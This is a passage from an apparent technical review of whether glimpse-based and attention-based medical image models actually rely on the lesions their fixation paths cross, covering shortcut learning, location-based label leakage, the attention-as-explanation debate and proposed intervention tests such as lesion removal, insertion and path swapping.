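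They then used the radiologists' boxes to discourage the shortcut. One method scrambles the pixels outside the boxes and penalises the network if its internal features for the scrambled film differ from those for the original. This raised the AUC to 0.68, while the simpler method of training only on scrambled films raised it to 0.56. So boxes can reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut that would make it dangerous at a new hospital. An experiment like that of Pesce and colleagues would not show this benefit, because its training and test films came from the same hospitals.

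The same study is also the best evidence against judging such a model by where it appears to look. The method that raised the AUC to 0.68 reduced the overlap between the network's heatmaps and the boxes, from an already low 0.05 to 0.02 on one type of map. Another method, which penalises sensitivity to pixels outside the boxes, raised the overlap on a different type of map from 0.10 to 0.17, but its AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues found no reliable link between better overlap and better performance on their real X-rays, although they found one on simple artificial images.

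Training with boxes could also reduce performance. Without the planted shortcut, the ordinary network had an AUC of 0.76, and the two methods that scramble pixels lowered it to 0.60 and 0.50. The area around a lesion can contain legitimate evidence, which a network loses if it learns to ignore that area. Viviano and colleagues used small training sets and extreme shortcuts, so the effects may differ in size on ordinary hospital data.

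Training with bounding boxes could help a strict glimpse model more than the whole-film networks in that study, because side markers and pacemakers can't influence a strict glimpse model if none of its patches include them. But RAMAF's bonus applies only to films with marked lesions, so it doesn't directly discourage the model from looking at a pacemaker on other films. A 140-pixel window centred on a lesion also includes a good deal of the surrounding image.

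Withholding some of the boxes from training would recover part of the lost evidence. If a model earned its bonus only for lesions in the right lung, for example, training would not have directly rewarded hits in the left lung. Some of what the model learned about where to look would still carry over to the left lung, so its hit rate there would also need to be compared with that of paths borrowed from other patients.

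## How a path can cross the lesion while the decision rests on something else

Some researchers argue that a glimpse path needs no outside check, because a model that reads only selected patches can't use anything else. Elsayed, Kornblith and Le (2019), in *Saccader*, write that selecting the relevant parts of an image "provides interpretability by design". Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, question whether soft attention explains a model's predictions, but they too describe the inputs that hard attention selects as "by construction responsible for model output".

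Saccader classifies everyday photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. Its classifier can score a 77-pixel patch at any of 361 places, and the answer is the average of the scores at six places the model selects. With a stronger classifier and sharper images, it classified 75% of photographs correctly using patches that covered less than a third of each one. The classifier receives no coordinates and has no memory, so anyone can calculate how much each patch added to the answer. This calculation isn't possible for the chest X-ray models because their memory merges the patches before the answer is produced.

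The claim is right that regions outside every patch can't affect the decision. But the patches are "responsible" for it only as a group, so an individual patch, or an object within one, may not have contributed.

Elsayed and colleagues point out another gap. The part of Saccader that picks the patches reads the entire image, so "the patch selection process remains difficult to interpret". If that part has already recognised a breed of dog, it could pick the six patches that look most like the breed. The classifier would then read only those patches, although the decision came from the whole photograph. As evidence that the patches matter, they blacked them out and gave the photographs to a separate network. Its accuracy fell further than when they blacked out patches picked by other policies. The patches therefore contain useful information, but the test doesn't measure how much Saccader's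 own answer depends on them.

### What else the patches contain

A patch on a lesion mostly shows other things. In the model of Pesce and colleagues, the sharp patch is about 6 cm across on a film 40 cm wide, and a round 15 mm nodule takes up about 4.5% of its area. The rest shows ribs, blood vessels and other nearby structures. It may also show signs of treatment. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, so a patch on the edge of the collapsed lung may include the tube. If the classifier has learned to recognise the tube, its decision depends on the tube even though the path crosses the lesion.

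The wide patch is about 12.5 cm across, and the same nodule takes up about 1.1% of it. If the nodule is 5 cm from the edge of the heart, a glimpse centred on the nodule also includes that edge at half resolution. The printed path shows a hit on the nodule whether the classifier used the nodule or the heart edge.

Some clues are present in every patch. X-ray machines produce images that differ in brightness and grain, and hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move. A classifier could learn to recognise the portable machine from any part of the film, including the part with the lesion. Glimpses that avoid the lettering in the corners would still contain this clue.

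A context view is a larger source of evidence that doesn't appear in the path. It can make the glimpses almost unnecessary, as on the simple Camelyon16 slides. Even when the classifier has no access to the context view, the view influences where the model looks.

### When the choice of place carries the diagnosis

In path encoding, the classifier infers the diagnosis from the glimpses' locations, regardless of what they show. This can happen when the location policy has information that the classifier lacks.

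Suppose a coarse view detects disease with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). It relies on a sign other than the lesion, such as a general haziness of the film. The policy sends the glimpses to region A of the lungs if it suspects disease and to region B if it doesn't. The classifier ignores the pixels and reads only the coordinates, answering "lesion" for A and "normal" for B. Suppose also that 60% of lesions are in A, whether or not the coarse view detects the disease, that B contains none, and that glimpses sent to A reach every lesion there. For 500 diseased and 500 healthy patients, the results are:

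| Patients | Number | Lesion reached? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, sent to A, lesion in A | 240 | Yes | Right |
| Diseased, sent to A, lesion elsewhere | 160 | No | Right |
| Diseased, sent to B | 100 | No | Wrong |
| Healthy, sent to A | 100 | – | Wrong |
| Healthy, sent to B | 400 | – | Right |

The model is 80% accurate, and its path reaches the lesion in 240 of the 500 diseased patients (48%), although the model never uses a lesion pixel. If B contained the other 40% of lesions, the hit rate would be 56%.

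The example also produces a misleading link between hits and correct answers. The diagnosis is right for every patient whose lesion the path reaches, but for only 62% of the diseased patients whose lesion it misses. Suspicion from the coarse view causes both the hits and the correct answers, but a researcher could easily conclude that seeing the lesion helped.

Borrowed paths reveal the problem only if the researcher pairs patients by disease. A path from another diseased patient goes to A 80% of the time and reaches 48% of lesions, the same as the patient's own path. A path from a randomly chosen patient goes to A half the time and reaches only 30% of lesions. If the researcher compared the patient's own path only with random ones, the model would seem to search each film for its lesion.

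Path encoding still works when the fixations are sampled randomly. If a policy with the 105-pixel scatter of Pesce and colleagues' model aims at one of two points 210 pixels apart, a single fixation is nearer to the intended point 84% of the time. The average of six fixations is nearer to it more than 99% of the time, enough to convey a yes-or-no diagnosis reliably.

### Cognitive scores that steer a path through the brain

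One published medical model has the features that would allow path encoding. In *NEURO-DRAM*, Wood, Cole and Booth (2019) trained a three-dimensional glimpse model to recognise Alzheimer's disease on MRI scans. The model takes six glimpses of 40 × 40 × 40 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), which together cover less than a tenth of the brain. On 70 test scans, half from patients and half from healthy volunteers, its accuracy was 98.5%, compared with 87.5% for a network that processed the whole scan. The path crossed the hippocampus, the ventricles and the parietal cortex, where Alzheimer's disease is known to cause changes. Wood and colleagues regard the path as a natural form of explanation and a way to discover signs of less well understood diseases.

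The model also receives each person's age, sex, education, ethnicity, race, genetic risk and cognitive scores. One score is based on the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), a clinician's assessment of memory and daily functioning, and others come from memory and thinking tests. Doctors use such scores to diagnose dementia, so they nearly reveal the label. Wood and colleagues knew that a classifier could rely on this information instead of the scan, and designed the model so that the scores affect only where it looks.

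What follows is an original analysis of the published design, not a fault that anyone has demonstrated. The scores could still reach the classifier in four steps:

1. A small network turns the scores into the starting state of the upper layer of the memory.
2. The location network reads the upper layer and chooses the next location.
3. The glimpse network multiplies the features of the patch by a code for its location.
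4. The lower layer of the memory stores the result, and the classifier reads that layer.

Wood and colleagues checked that no gradient flows from the classifier to the network that receives the scores, and conclude that the model can't learn to classify from the scores. But REINFORCE trains the location network and the score network without such a gradient. It rewards them whenever the final diagnosis is right, regardless of what the diagnosis was based on.

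Even before training, the score network would probably place glimpses slightly differently for people with poor scores than for people with good ones. The classifier, which learns by backpropagation, could learn that one location goes with Alzheimer's disease more often than another. REINFORCE would then reward the policy for separating the two groups further, which would make location an even better clue.

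Removing the location code would not fully hide the glimpse's location from the classifier. Wood and colleagues aligned every brain to the same template, so the same coordinates show much the same anatomy in everyone. A classifier could recognise a piece of the hippocampus or the parietal cortex and infer where the policy had sent the glimpse.

Wood and colleagues also blanked the images and supplied only the clinical information. Accuracy fell to 54%, about the same as guessing. This rules out a classifier that can use the scores without the image, but not one that gets them through the locations, because step 3 multiplies the location code by the image features. Suppose the location code is (1, 0) for one place and (0, 1) for another, and ordinary brain tissue gives the features (5, 5). The products are (5, 0) and (0, 5), so the classifier can tell the places apart even though the tissue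 looks the same. If a blank patch gives the features (0, 0), both products are (0, 0), so blanking the image also erases the location. A real network may not turn a blank patch into exact zeros, but its classifier could also fail because it never trained on blank patches.

The results on new patients don't show whether the decision depends on tissue either. On 230 people from a second collection, OASIS, accuracy was 99.8%, while the whole-scan network's fell to 71.3%. OASIS lacks some of the test scores, so Wood and colleagues copied them from the most similar person in the original collection, judged by age, sex, education and CDR. Because CDR is a dementia score, the path still depended on one. Scans from another hospital may look different, which could mislead a network that relies on tissue, but a code based on locations would still work.

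There are also good reasons to believe the model uses the scans. Shrinkage of the hippocampus is a real sign of the disease, and the three example paths in the paper follow much the same route. A route that hardly varies is unlikely to be a crude code like A and B, though small shifts could still carry information. Training the same model without cognitive scores would show how much of its eleven-point lead came from them, and swapping paths between patients would test directly for such a code.

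### A digit from one pixel

Systems similar to glimpse models have learned path encoding. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that explain data with two networks. A selector reads the whole input and chooses a few features to reveal, and a predictor guesses the label from those features. Methods such as L2X and INVASE train the two together. A glimpse model whose policy has a context view works in much the same way.

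On handwritten digits, Jethani and colleagues let L2X reveal only one of 784 pixels. The predictor was still right 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw the whole image. The brightness of one pixel isn't enough to distinguish ten digits that well. The selector recognises the digit and signals it by which pixel it reveals, and the predictor learns which pixel means which digit.

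Jethani and colleagues also proved that training rewards this. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and each revealed feature is penalized, the best solution reveals at most one feature. When the label is uncertain, different combinations of revealed features can stand for different probabilities. Glimpse models usually have a fixed number of glimpses and aren't rewarded for using fewer, so their training gives less incentive to replace evidence with a code. But L2X also has a fixed number, so that doesn't rule out a code. A code becomes useful when the permitted features contain too little evidence, which could easily happen with seven small glimpses and one nodule.

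A second proof concerns features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. For a patient with chest pain, an abnormal troponin result makes heart imaging the useful test, while a normal one may make a chest X-ray more useful. The selector can use the troponin result to choose the test and then reveal only the test. The explanation then leaves out troponin, although the prediction depended on it. In NEURO-DRAM, the cognitive scores likewise help choose the path but don't appear on it.

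To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues developed EVAL-X, a separate evaluator that trains on inputs with a random half of the features hidden. It never trains on the selector's choices, so it can't learn any code in them. If the selected features contain real evidence, the evaluator should predict well from them. They also developed REAL-X, which trains its predictor on random selections in the same way, and BASE-X, a control that resembles REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together.

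| Method | Digits, own predictor | Digits, EVAL-X | Radiologists' average rank, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 1.08 |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 2.85 |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 3.57 |

L2X had the most accurate predictor and the least informative selections. The gap between REAL-X and BASE-X suggests that joint training is the cause. EVAL-X probably isn't very accurate on a single pixel, since it was trained on random halves of the image, which have about 392 pixels, but no valid evaluator could get close to 96% from one pixel. The middle scores are less certain.

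They then used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. A network reading the whole film scored 78.0%. L2X scored 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% under EVAL-X, and BASE-X scored 74.3% and 51.7% on the same two measures. INVASE scored 52.3% under EVAL-X, so EVAL-X did little better than guessing with the selections from any of the three. REAL-X scored higher, and its selections lay around the margins of the heart.

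Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 of the films by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. They nearly always ranked REAL-X first. They also clearly preferred BASE-X to L2X, although the evaluator could barely predict the diagnosis from either method's selections. Experts can therefore favor selections that look sensible over ones that don't, even when neither kind supports the prediction.

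The same check would work for glimpse models. Researchers could train a new classifier on random paths with the same number of glimpses, then test it on the paths the model chose. They should not train it on the model's own paths, because it could then learn the code as well. Random paths rarely reach small lesions, so the new classifier would need many films to learn what a nodule looks like.

### When a selection leaks information

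Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, turned the problem into a formal definition. Let x_S be the values of the selected features and y the label. A selector has no label leakage if

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, the selector chose S)

for every possible selection. In other words, once we know what the selected features show, learning that the selector chose them should tell us nothing more about the label. The example with regions A and B fails this test. Suppose a patch from A shows tissue that is equally common in healthy and diseased patients. Its pixels alone leave the probability of disease at 50%, but knowing that the policy chose A raises it to 80%.

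Feature leakage is defined similarly, as a choice of features that reveals the values of unselected ones. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values in that selection. They propose a method that meets this condition by selecting features in steps, using only the values it has already revealed. The first step has no revealed values to use, so it is the same for every input.

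Even in a strict glimpse model without a context view, the path can cross the lesion while the decision rests on something else. The models of Pesce and colleagues start at the centre of every film and choose each later fixation from what they have already seen. Their paths can't pass on information from pixels outside the patches, as long as the wide squares count as part of the patches. This is an advantage over NEURO-DRAM and AdaptiveNN, but it doesn't show which patches determined the answer. A model could settle on a diagnosis from the first glimpse, over the heart and spine, before the path reaches a nodule.

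Oosterhuis and colleagues also tested existing methods on an artificial problem with ten binary features, for which they could closely approximate the best result possible without leakage. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all exceeded that result, so they must leak. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) nevertheless list REAL-X as a method that avoids leakage. Their own method trains the two networks together but replaces hidden features with random realistic values instead of a fixed blank, which makes it harder for the predictor to tell what is missing. They found no leakage in their experiments.

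The two groups seem to mean different things by leakage. Suppose the label is the sum of two coin flips, each 0 or 1. A predictor that has learned no secret code predicts 1 when it sees neither coin, because 1 is the average. A selector that sees both coins can reveal nothing when the sum is 1 and both coins otherwise. The predictor is then always right, although it sees only one coin on average. Because it has learned no code, it passes the standard that Ellinson and colleagues apply to REAL-X. But the selector has used hidden information to choose what to reveal, which breaks the condition that Oosterhuis and colleagues set.

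A glimpse policy with a context view could do something similar on a chest X-ray. If the blurred film suggests disease, the policy could select the shadow that most resembles a nodule, and if the film looks normal, it could select only clear lung. A classifier that relied only on what the patches show would then reach the diagnosis the blurred film had suggested. The patches would look like evidence for that diagnosis, but the policy would have selected them to fit it.

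EVAL-X can miss this kind of selection. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations of film reviews built from the predicted label alone, by picking words that usually accompany it. With ten words per review, EVAL-X predicted the label 83.7% of the time, above the cutoff meant to expose encoding. The words were real evidence about the reviews, but their selection did not depend on how the model had reached its prediction.

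Clean training data don't prevent the problem either. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes a selector for beer reviews that reveals a full stop in positive reviews and not in negative ones. A full stop carries no information about the beer, so the selector alone creates its link to the label. On a chest film, any landmark that every patient has could serve the same purpose.

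### The dispute over attention as explanation

Soft attention can also pass on information this way. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang et al., 2021) calls the result a combinatorial shortcut. For example, a text classifier could attend to the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. The later layers could then classify the review just by checking which position had the weight.

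Bai and colleagues tested this on film reviews by adding the same four meaningless tokens, A, B, C and D, to each one. The model could attend only to these and to the first five words. In one version, it put 68.0% of its attention on A for positive reviews and 93.4% on B, C and D for negative reviews. They propose training the later layers with random attention first, freezing them, and only then training the attention. For a glimpse model, that would mean training the classifier on random paths before training the policy.

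This is one possible cause of a problem researchers were already debating. Jain and Wallace had tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of text classifiers. They found that the weights agreed only weakly with other measures of importance, such as the change in output after removing a word. They also searched for different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to "waste", but moving the attention to "was" gave the same score. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a milder conclusion, that attention "noisily predicts" importance but isn't a fail-safe guide to it.

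Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. They also argued that we learn little from imposing weights from outside, because the model learned its attention and its other layers together. They trained whole models to give the same answers with different attention. This worked on some datasets, but the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search, and the new weights were usually less useful. In a simple network that read each word separately, the original weights scored 0.753 at detecting diabetes from hospital notes, and the alternative weights scored 0.503.

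In their simplest test, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On a set of news articles, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, and they concluded that attention can't explain a prediction that doesn't need it. The same argument applies to glimpse models, with random locations in place of equal weights. In Qaiser and Rajpoot's HER2 study, the version without the overlap penalty beat random locations by only one point, so its path could explain very little of its success. Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained their models from different random starting points to see how much the attention varied by chance. Researchers could compare the paths of retrained glimpse models in the same way.

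The objection about alternative explanations also applies to glimpse paths. If a patient has two nodules, a path to either one could lead to the same correct diagnosis, and neither path would be a false account of the decision. So if the answer stays the same after the path is changed, the result is ambiguous when the new path shows other evidence of disease and more informative when it shows none. Forcing a glimpse model along an unfamiliar path also raises the problem of imposed weights, because its classifier was trained only on paths that its own policy chose.

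Another criticism applies only to some glimpse models. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) point out that the attention weight on a word belongs to an internal state computed from the whole text, so a high weight on "waste" may reflect words elsewhere in the review. Strict cropping prevents this within a patch because the model computes the patch's features only from the pixels inside it. FoveaTer and AdaptiveNN don't prevent it, since they process the whole image before or alongside their fixations. Even with strict cropping, the recurrent memory combines each glimpse with the earlier ones, so the last patch on the path may not be the one that determined the answer.

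Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. A path that crosses the lesion is plausible to a radiologist almost by definition. That may be enough if the radiologist uses the path only to decide where to look on the film, but the path needs to be faithful if it makes the radiologist more willing to accept the model's diagnosis.

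## How to test whether the decision depends on the lesion

An intervention test changes the lesion, the glimpse or the path and measures how the model's output changes. For example, Qaiser and Rajpoot replaced learned glimpse locations with random ones, and Wood and colleagues blanked the scans. Neither paper reports removing a lesion, inserting one or giving the model another patient's path, and neither do the AdaptiveNN paper or the papers by Pesce and colleagues and by Ypsilantis and Montana. The evidence on those three tests comes from networks that read the whole image, glimpse models for photographs, and vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words.

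### Removing the lesion

The most direct test is to erase the lesion from the image and run the model again. An inpainting program fills the area inside the lesion's outline with simulated tissue that matches its surroundings, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The researcher then measures how far the model's probability of "lesion" falls.

It can fall for two reasons. The path may stay the same, so that the classifier now receives healthy tissue where the nodule was. Or the path may change, because the policy no longer has a nodule to steer towards, so that the classifier receives different patches. Replaying the original path on the edited film separates the two. Let f(x, l) be the probability of "lesion" for film x and path l, let x′ be the edited film, and let l′ be the path the model chooses on it. The total fall is then

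f(x, l) − f(x′, l′) = [f(x, l) − f(x′, l)] + [f(x′, l) − f(x′, l′)]

The first bracket is the effect of the lesion's pixels with the path held fixed. The second is the effect of changing the path on the edited film, which has no lesion. Suppose the probability is 0.85 on the original film, 0.45 on the edited film with the old path, and 0.30 with the new one. The pixels account for 0.40 of the 0.55 fall, and the path for 0.15. Neither path can show the lesion in the edited film, so a large second bracket means the classifier responds to other tissue or to the locations themselves.

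If the policy draws its fixations at random, two runs on the same film differ. To keep this variation out of the comparison between films, the researcher should use the mean locations or reuse the same random offsets on both films.

Replaying the model's old glimpse path on an edited image also tests whether the classifier receives information only from the patches. If the edit lies outside every patch, including the wide ones, a strict glimpse model must give exactly the same output. Any change means that information reaches the classifier by another route, such as a context view.

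Inpainting leaves traces, and the model may respond to those instead of the missing lesion. Researchers usually control for this by making an edit of the same size on healthy tissue and subtracting its effect. For a glimpse model, the control edit has to lie inside a patch that the model takes. Otherwise it can't affect the output, and a reaction to editing traces would look like a reaction to the missing lesion.

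Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, used the same kind of control when preparing training photographs. They hid the object a question was about, by blurring it or covering it with another piece of the photograph, so that the right response became "unanswerable". They also made the same edits in places irrelevant to the question, and kept those photographs only if the original answer still held. A model trained on both sets can't simply treat signs of editing as a cue to respond "unanswerable".

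The direction of the change matters as well as its size. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the image regions that soft-attention models weighted most. In many cases the model became more confident in its answer, so the region had been counting against that answer. An average of absolute changes would hide this. When the model is nearly certain, a large effect can also appear as a small change in probability. A fall in the probability of "abnormal" from 0.999 to 0.98 multiplies the odds of "normal" by about 20, so it is better to report the change in log-odds too. If a film has two nodules, the researcher should also remove both together, since either one may be enough for the diagnosis.

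### When the edit misleads

Many studies cover the lesion with a black rectangle, which is simpler than inpainting but doesn't resemble anything in a real film. *CheXthought* (2026) describes such a test on chest X-rays, with the region that defines each finding blacked out. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a vision-language model, still reported the finding in 19.6% of cases. The rate was 75% for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), 41.6% for pneumothorax and 0% for an enlarged heart.

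The 75% doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the fluid, because fluid can extend beyond the blacked-out region and an enlarged heart often accompanies it. Interpreting that figure would also require knowing how often the model reports effusion in similar patients who don't have it. It's also unclear from the 0% whether the model measures the heart, since a black shape in the middle of the chest might stop it from reporting an enlarged heart for other reasons. Placing a black rectangle of equal size elsewhere would help check this.

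A mask can also reveal information about the lesion it covers. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) hid skin lesions in three steps and trained a new network at each step. Blacking out the lesion left its silhouette, which shows whether the border is irregular. A black rectangle hid the border but still showed the lesion's size, and melanomas tend to be larger than harmless moles. So they enlarged every rectangle to at least 250 × 250 pixels in images of 299 × 299, about 70% of the area. The network still had an AUC above 67%, which is what 157 dermatologists scored on a separate set of images. A network given blank images scored 50%. Bissoto and colleagues blame bias in the datasets, such as traces of how the photographs were taken. But even the last mask may reveal a little about the lesion's position and size, because they centred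 it on the lesion and made it larger when the lesion needed more room.

Training a new network on masked images solves the problem of unfamiliar black shapes, but it shows only that the rest of the image contains enough information to predict the label, not that the original network used that information. Testing the original network requires editing its input without retraining it.

*Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) did both with networks that process the whole image. It used 93,203 chest X-rays and five findings. Networks trained and tested with a rectangle covering the lungs still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every finding. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.77. Networks trained on full X-rays did better on X-rays without the lungs than on X-rays showing only the lungs.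 On photographs of the retina, by contrast, the AUC for glaucoma fell from 0.68 for a network trained and tested on full images to 0.44 for one trained and tested with a rectangle over the optic disc, where doctors look for the disease.

A chest film can still show disease after the lungs are masked, so the chest results may not be the shortcuts they look like. Effusion collects outside the lung and may remain visible when a mask follows the lung's outline, which is one reason Sourget and colleagues also asked a radiology resident to read masked films. Erasing a small lesion can leave signs of disease too. A tumour that blocks an airway can collapse the lung behind it, and the collapse remains in the film after the tumour is erased. A small fall in the model's output would then understate how much the model relies on the disease.

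Sourget and colleagues also enlarged their masks in steps. For most findings, the AUC dropped most sharply only when the mask hid most of the film. Researchers could enlarge an inpainted area around a nodule in the same way, with a matching control at each size. If the AUC starts to fall as soon as the edit covers the nodule, that suggests the model relies on the nodule, whereas a fall that starts only when the edit extends several centimetres further suggests it relies on the surroundings.

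### Adding a lesion to a healthy film

The insertion test reverses the removal test. The researcher adds a nodule to a healthy film, leaves everything else unchanged and measures how much the model's probability of "lesion" rises. X-ray absorption adds up along the beam, so the researcher can add the nodule's shadow without erasing overlapping ribs and vessels. As a control, the researcher blends in a piece of normal tissue the same way.

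The main advantage of this test is that the researcher can place the nodule anywhere. In real patients, large lesions are easier to reach and easier to recognise, and sicker patients may have drains and pacemakers. Choosing the nodule's size and position at random removes these links. Inserting the same nodule at 50 places in one healthy film would map where the model can detect it.

As before, the researcher should run the test once with the healthy film's path replayed and once with the path free. In the replayed run, only nodules inside the path's patches can raise the probability. The free run also shows whether the policy moves towards the new nodule. If the probability rises when the nodule falls in an old patch, but the policy never moves towards a nodule just outside one, the model can recognise nodules but can't search for them.

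Artificial nodules can be too easy to detect, because a sharp edge or unusual brightness might attract the policy or trigger the classifier. A model that detects them may still miss faint real nodules. Adding a nodule also leaves out other signs that come with real disease, such as scarring or enlarged lymph nodes, so a model that doesn't react may be relying on those signs.

### Changing the path and keeping the film

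Researchers can place one glimpse on the lesion or away from it while keeping the film and the other glimpses fixed. The difference in output measures the effect of looking at the lesion. The matching place in the other lung is a good place to move the glimpse as a control, because the anatomy is similar and the distance from the spine is the same.

As with imposed attention weights, the classifier may never have trained on such paths. Training on varied paths reduces this problem. Harvey and colleagues began training their bird models with glimpses at random places, and Rangrej and Clark (2021) also started with random glimpses in *Probabilistic Hard Attention Model For Sequentially Observed Scenes*. Forcing the same moves on a few healthy films would show how much of the change comes from the unfamiliar paths.

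Moving the crop slightly tests whether a model can tolerate the imprecise cropping expected in hospitals. *Order-Aware 2.5D Multiple Instance Learning for Preoperative MRI-Based Perineural Invasion Risk Assessment* (2026) did this with a model that predicts from a crop of a liver scan whether a bile duct cancer has spread along nerves. When the crop was moved by up to 10 mm within a slice and by up to one slice, the model's AUC was 0.759, close to its score with the original crops. But these tumours are often several centimetres across, so most of the tumour probably stayed in view, and the result can't show whether the prediction depends on it.

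Giving the model one patient's film with the fixation path from another patient, the donor, tests for path encoding. On a diseased film, the result is hard to interpret because the donor's path may miss the lesion, which should lower the probability of "lesion" even in a model that relies on the lesion. Healthy films are more informative because they contain no lesion. If paths from diseased donors produce a higher probability of "lesion" on these films than paths from healthy donors, the classifier must be responding to the locations themselves or to what normal tissue looks like there. The invented model that sends its glimpses to region A when it detects possible signs of disease would classify every healthy film given an A path as "lesion".

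### Removing coordinates and context

To test how much the classifier uses the glimpse coordinates, a researcher can set them all to the same value in the glimpse network's input, while keeping the patches and their order unchanged. If the policy uses the same memory as the classifier, this would also change the locations it selects, so the researcher has to replay the original sequence of locations.

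A good classifier should also use location to judge what a shadow is, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove there is a code. If constant coordinates remove the difference between diseased and healthy donor paths on the healthy films, the coordinates were carrying the diagnosis. If the difference remains, the classifier may be inferring the location from the anatomy in each patch.

The classifier in *Processing Megapixel Images with Deep Attention-Sampling Models* (Katharopoulos and Fleuret, 2019) receives no coordinates and averages its patches, so it can't use their order either. But a separate network chooses those patches from a small version of the whole image, and it could pick them to suit a diagnosis. Removing coordinates therefore rules out only the simplest way for the decision to bypass the lesion.

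A researcher can isolate the context view's direct effect on the classifier by changing the view and replaying the original path, and can test its effect on the path by giving the changed view only to the policy. Another patient's view is a better replacement than a blank one, which is as unnatural as a black rectangle. NEURO-DRAM's test used blank images, which could have erased the code it was meant to detect. If a healthy patient's view changes the classification of a diseased film to "normal" while the patches still show the nodule, the sharp patches have little influence on the decision.

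### Learned, random and fixed glimpses

Another test replaces the policy with randomly chosen locations and retrains the rest of the model with the same number and size of glimpses. This measures whether choosing where to look improves accuracy, not whether the original model relied on the locations it chose. Fixed locations, such as the seven most likely positions for a lesion, are a harder baseline to beat. Elsayed and colleagues also tried selecting the locations with the strongest edges. This rule did poorly on photographs, but on chest X-rays, comparing a policy with it could show whether the policy has learned anything beyond finding ribs and wires.

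Apart from Qaiser and Rajpoot's HER2 study, the closest medical example is Katharopoulos and Fleuret's test on 100 images of bowel tissue. The model had to detect whether an image contained any epithelial cells, which line the bowel. Each image was 500 × 500 pixels and each patch was 27 × 27, so ten patches covered at most 3% of the image. Katharopoulos and Fleuret ran the same comparison on photographs of roads, where the model had to read a speed limit sign or report that there was none.

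| Task and number of patches | Error, random places | Error, learned places |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue, 10 | 15.6% | 9.3% |
| Bowel tissue, 50 | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Speed limit signs, 5 | 53.1% | 8.9% |
| Speed limit signs, 10 | 47.2% | 9.5% |

Looking at random places worked fairly well on bowel tissue because a positive image contains hundreds of epithelial cells and the model needs to find only one. A lone nodule is more like the sign in a road photograph, which is usually small and the only one there, so random places nearly always miss it.

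Katharopoulos and Fleuret also compared their model's attention with that of a slower model that examines every patch. The two models had the same error rate, but the faster model's attention matched the distribution of epithelial cells less closely. They point out that this needn't harm classification but makes the attention map less useful for finding all the cells.

Comparing a learned policy with random glimpses can be unfair to the learned policy. Rangrej and Clark trained the 2014 glimpse design and a random version on five sets of small photographs, with seven glimpses per image. By the last glimpse, the learned policy classified house numbers better, but the random version did better on the other four sets, which show animals, vehicles and other objects. On those four sets, the random version also did better than an improved 2014 design that learned from its prediction after every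 glimpse. They suspected that this was partly because the learned model uses the same memory to classify and to choose where to look, while the random model can use all of its memory to classify.

To compare only the locations, the researchers trained one ordinary network on complete images, then tested it on images showing only the patches each model had selected. The learned policies still did worse than random selection on the four object datasets, so the locations themselves were poor. A third policy, which selected the location predicted to be most informative, did better than random selection on all five datasets. The shared network had never trained on images with most of the pixels missing, but this limitation applied equally to all the policies.

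For medical models, a common judge would also help with path encoding. If a model has learned a code in the locations it chooses, replacing them with random ones and retraining destroys the code, so accuracy falls even if the patches contained no useful evidence. A researcher could easily mistake that fall for proof that the model needed to look at the lesion. A judge trained on complete films would help avoid this mistake because, like EVAL-X, it has never learned the code.

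### Models that crop and zoom

Some recent vision-language models choose a region of an image and enlarge it before answering a question. They usually also see the whole image, so they resemble a glimpse model whose classifier has a very good context view. Researchers have tested several of these models by swapping the crop.

Zhao and colleagues did this with photographs containing a small target object. After a model's first crop request, they returned either a crop of the target or a random crop without it, then checked whether the model's next statement matched the crop.

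| Model | Reports seeing the target when it is absent | Reports not seeing the target when it is present |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| PixelReasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTWI | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes reported the target in nearly every crop, whether or not it was there. CodeV made the opposite error, missing targets that were in the crop, although it had been rewarded in training for zooming in on the right region. Pesce and colleagues similarly rewarded their model for looking inside the box, so it could also have learned where to look without learning to use what is there. However, the test measures only what a model writes about a crop, and a model could describe a crop wrongly and still use it to reach its answer.

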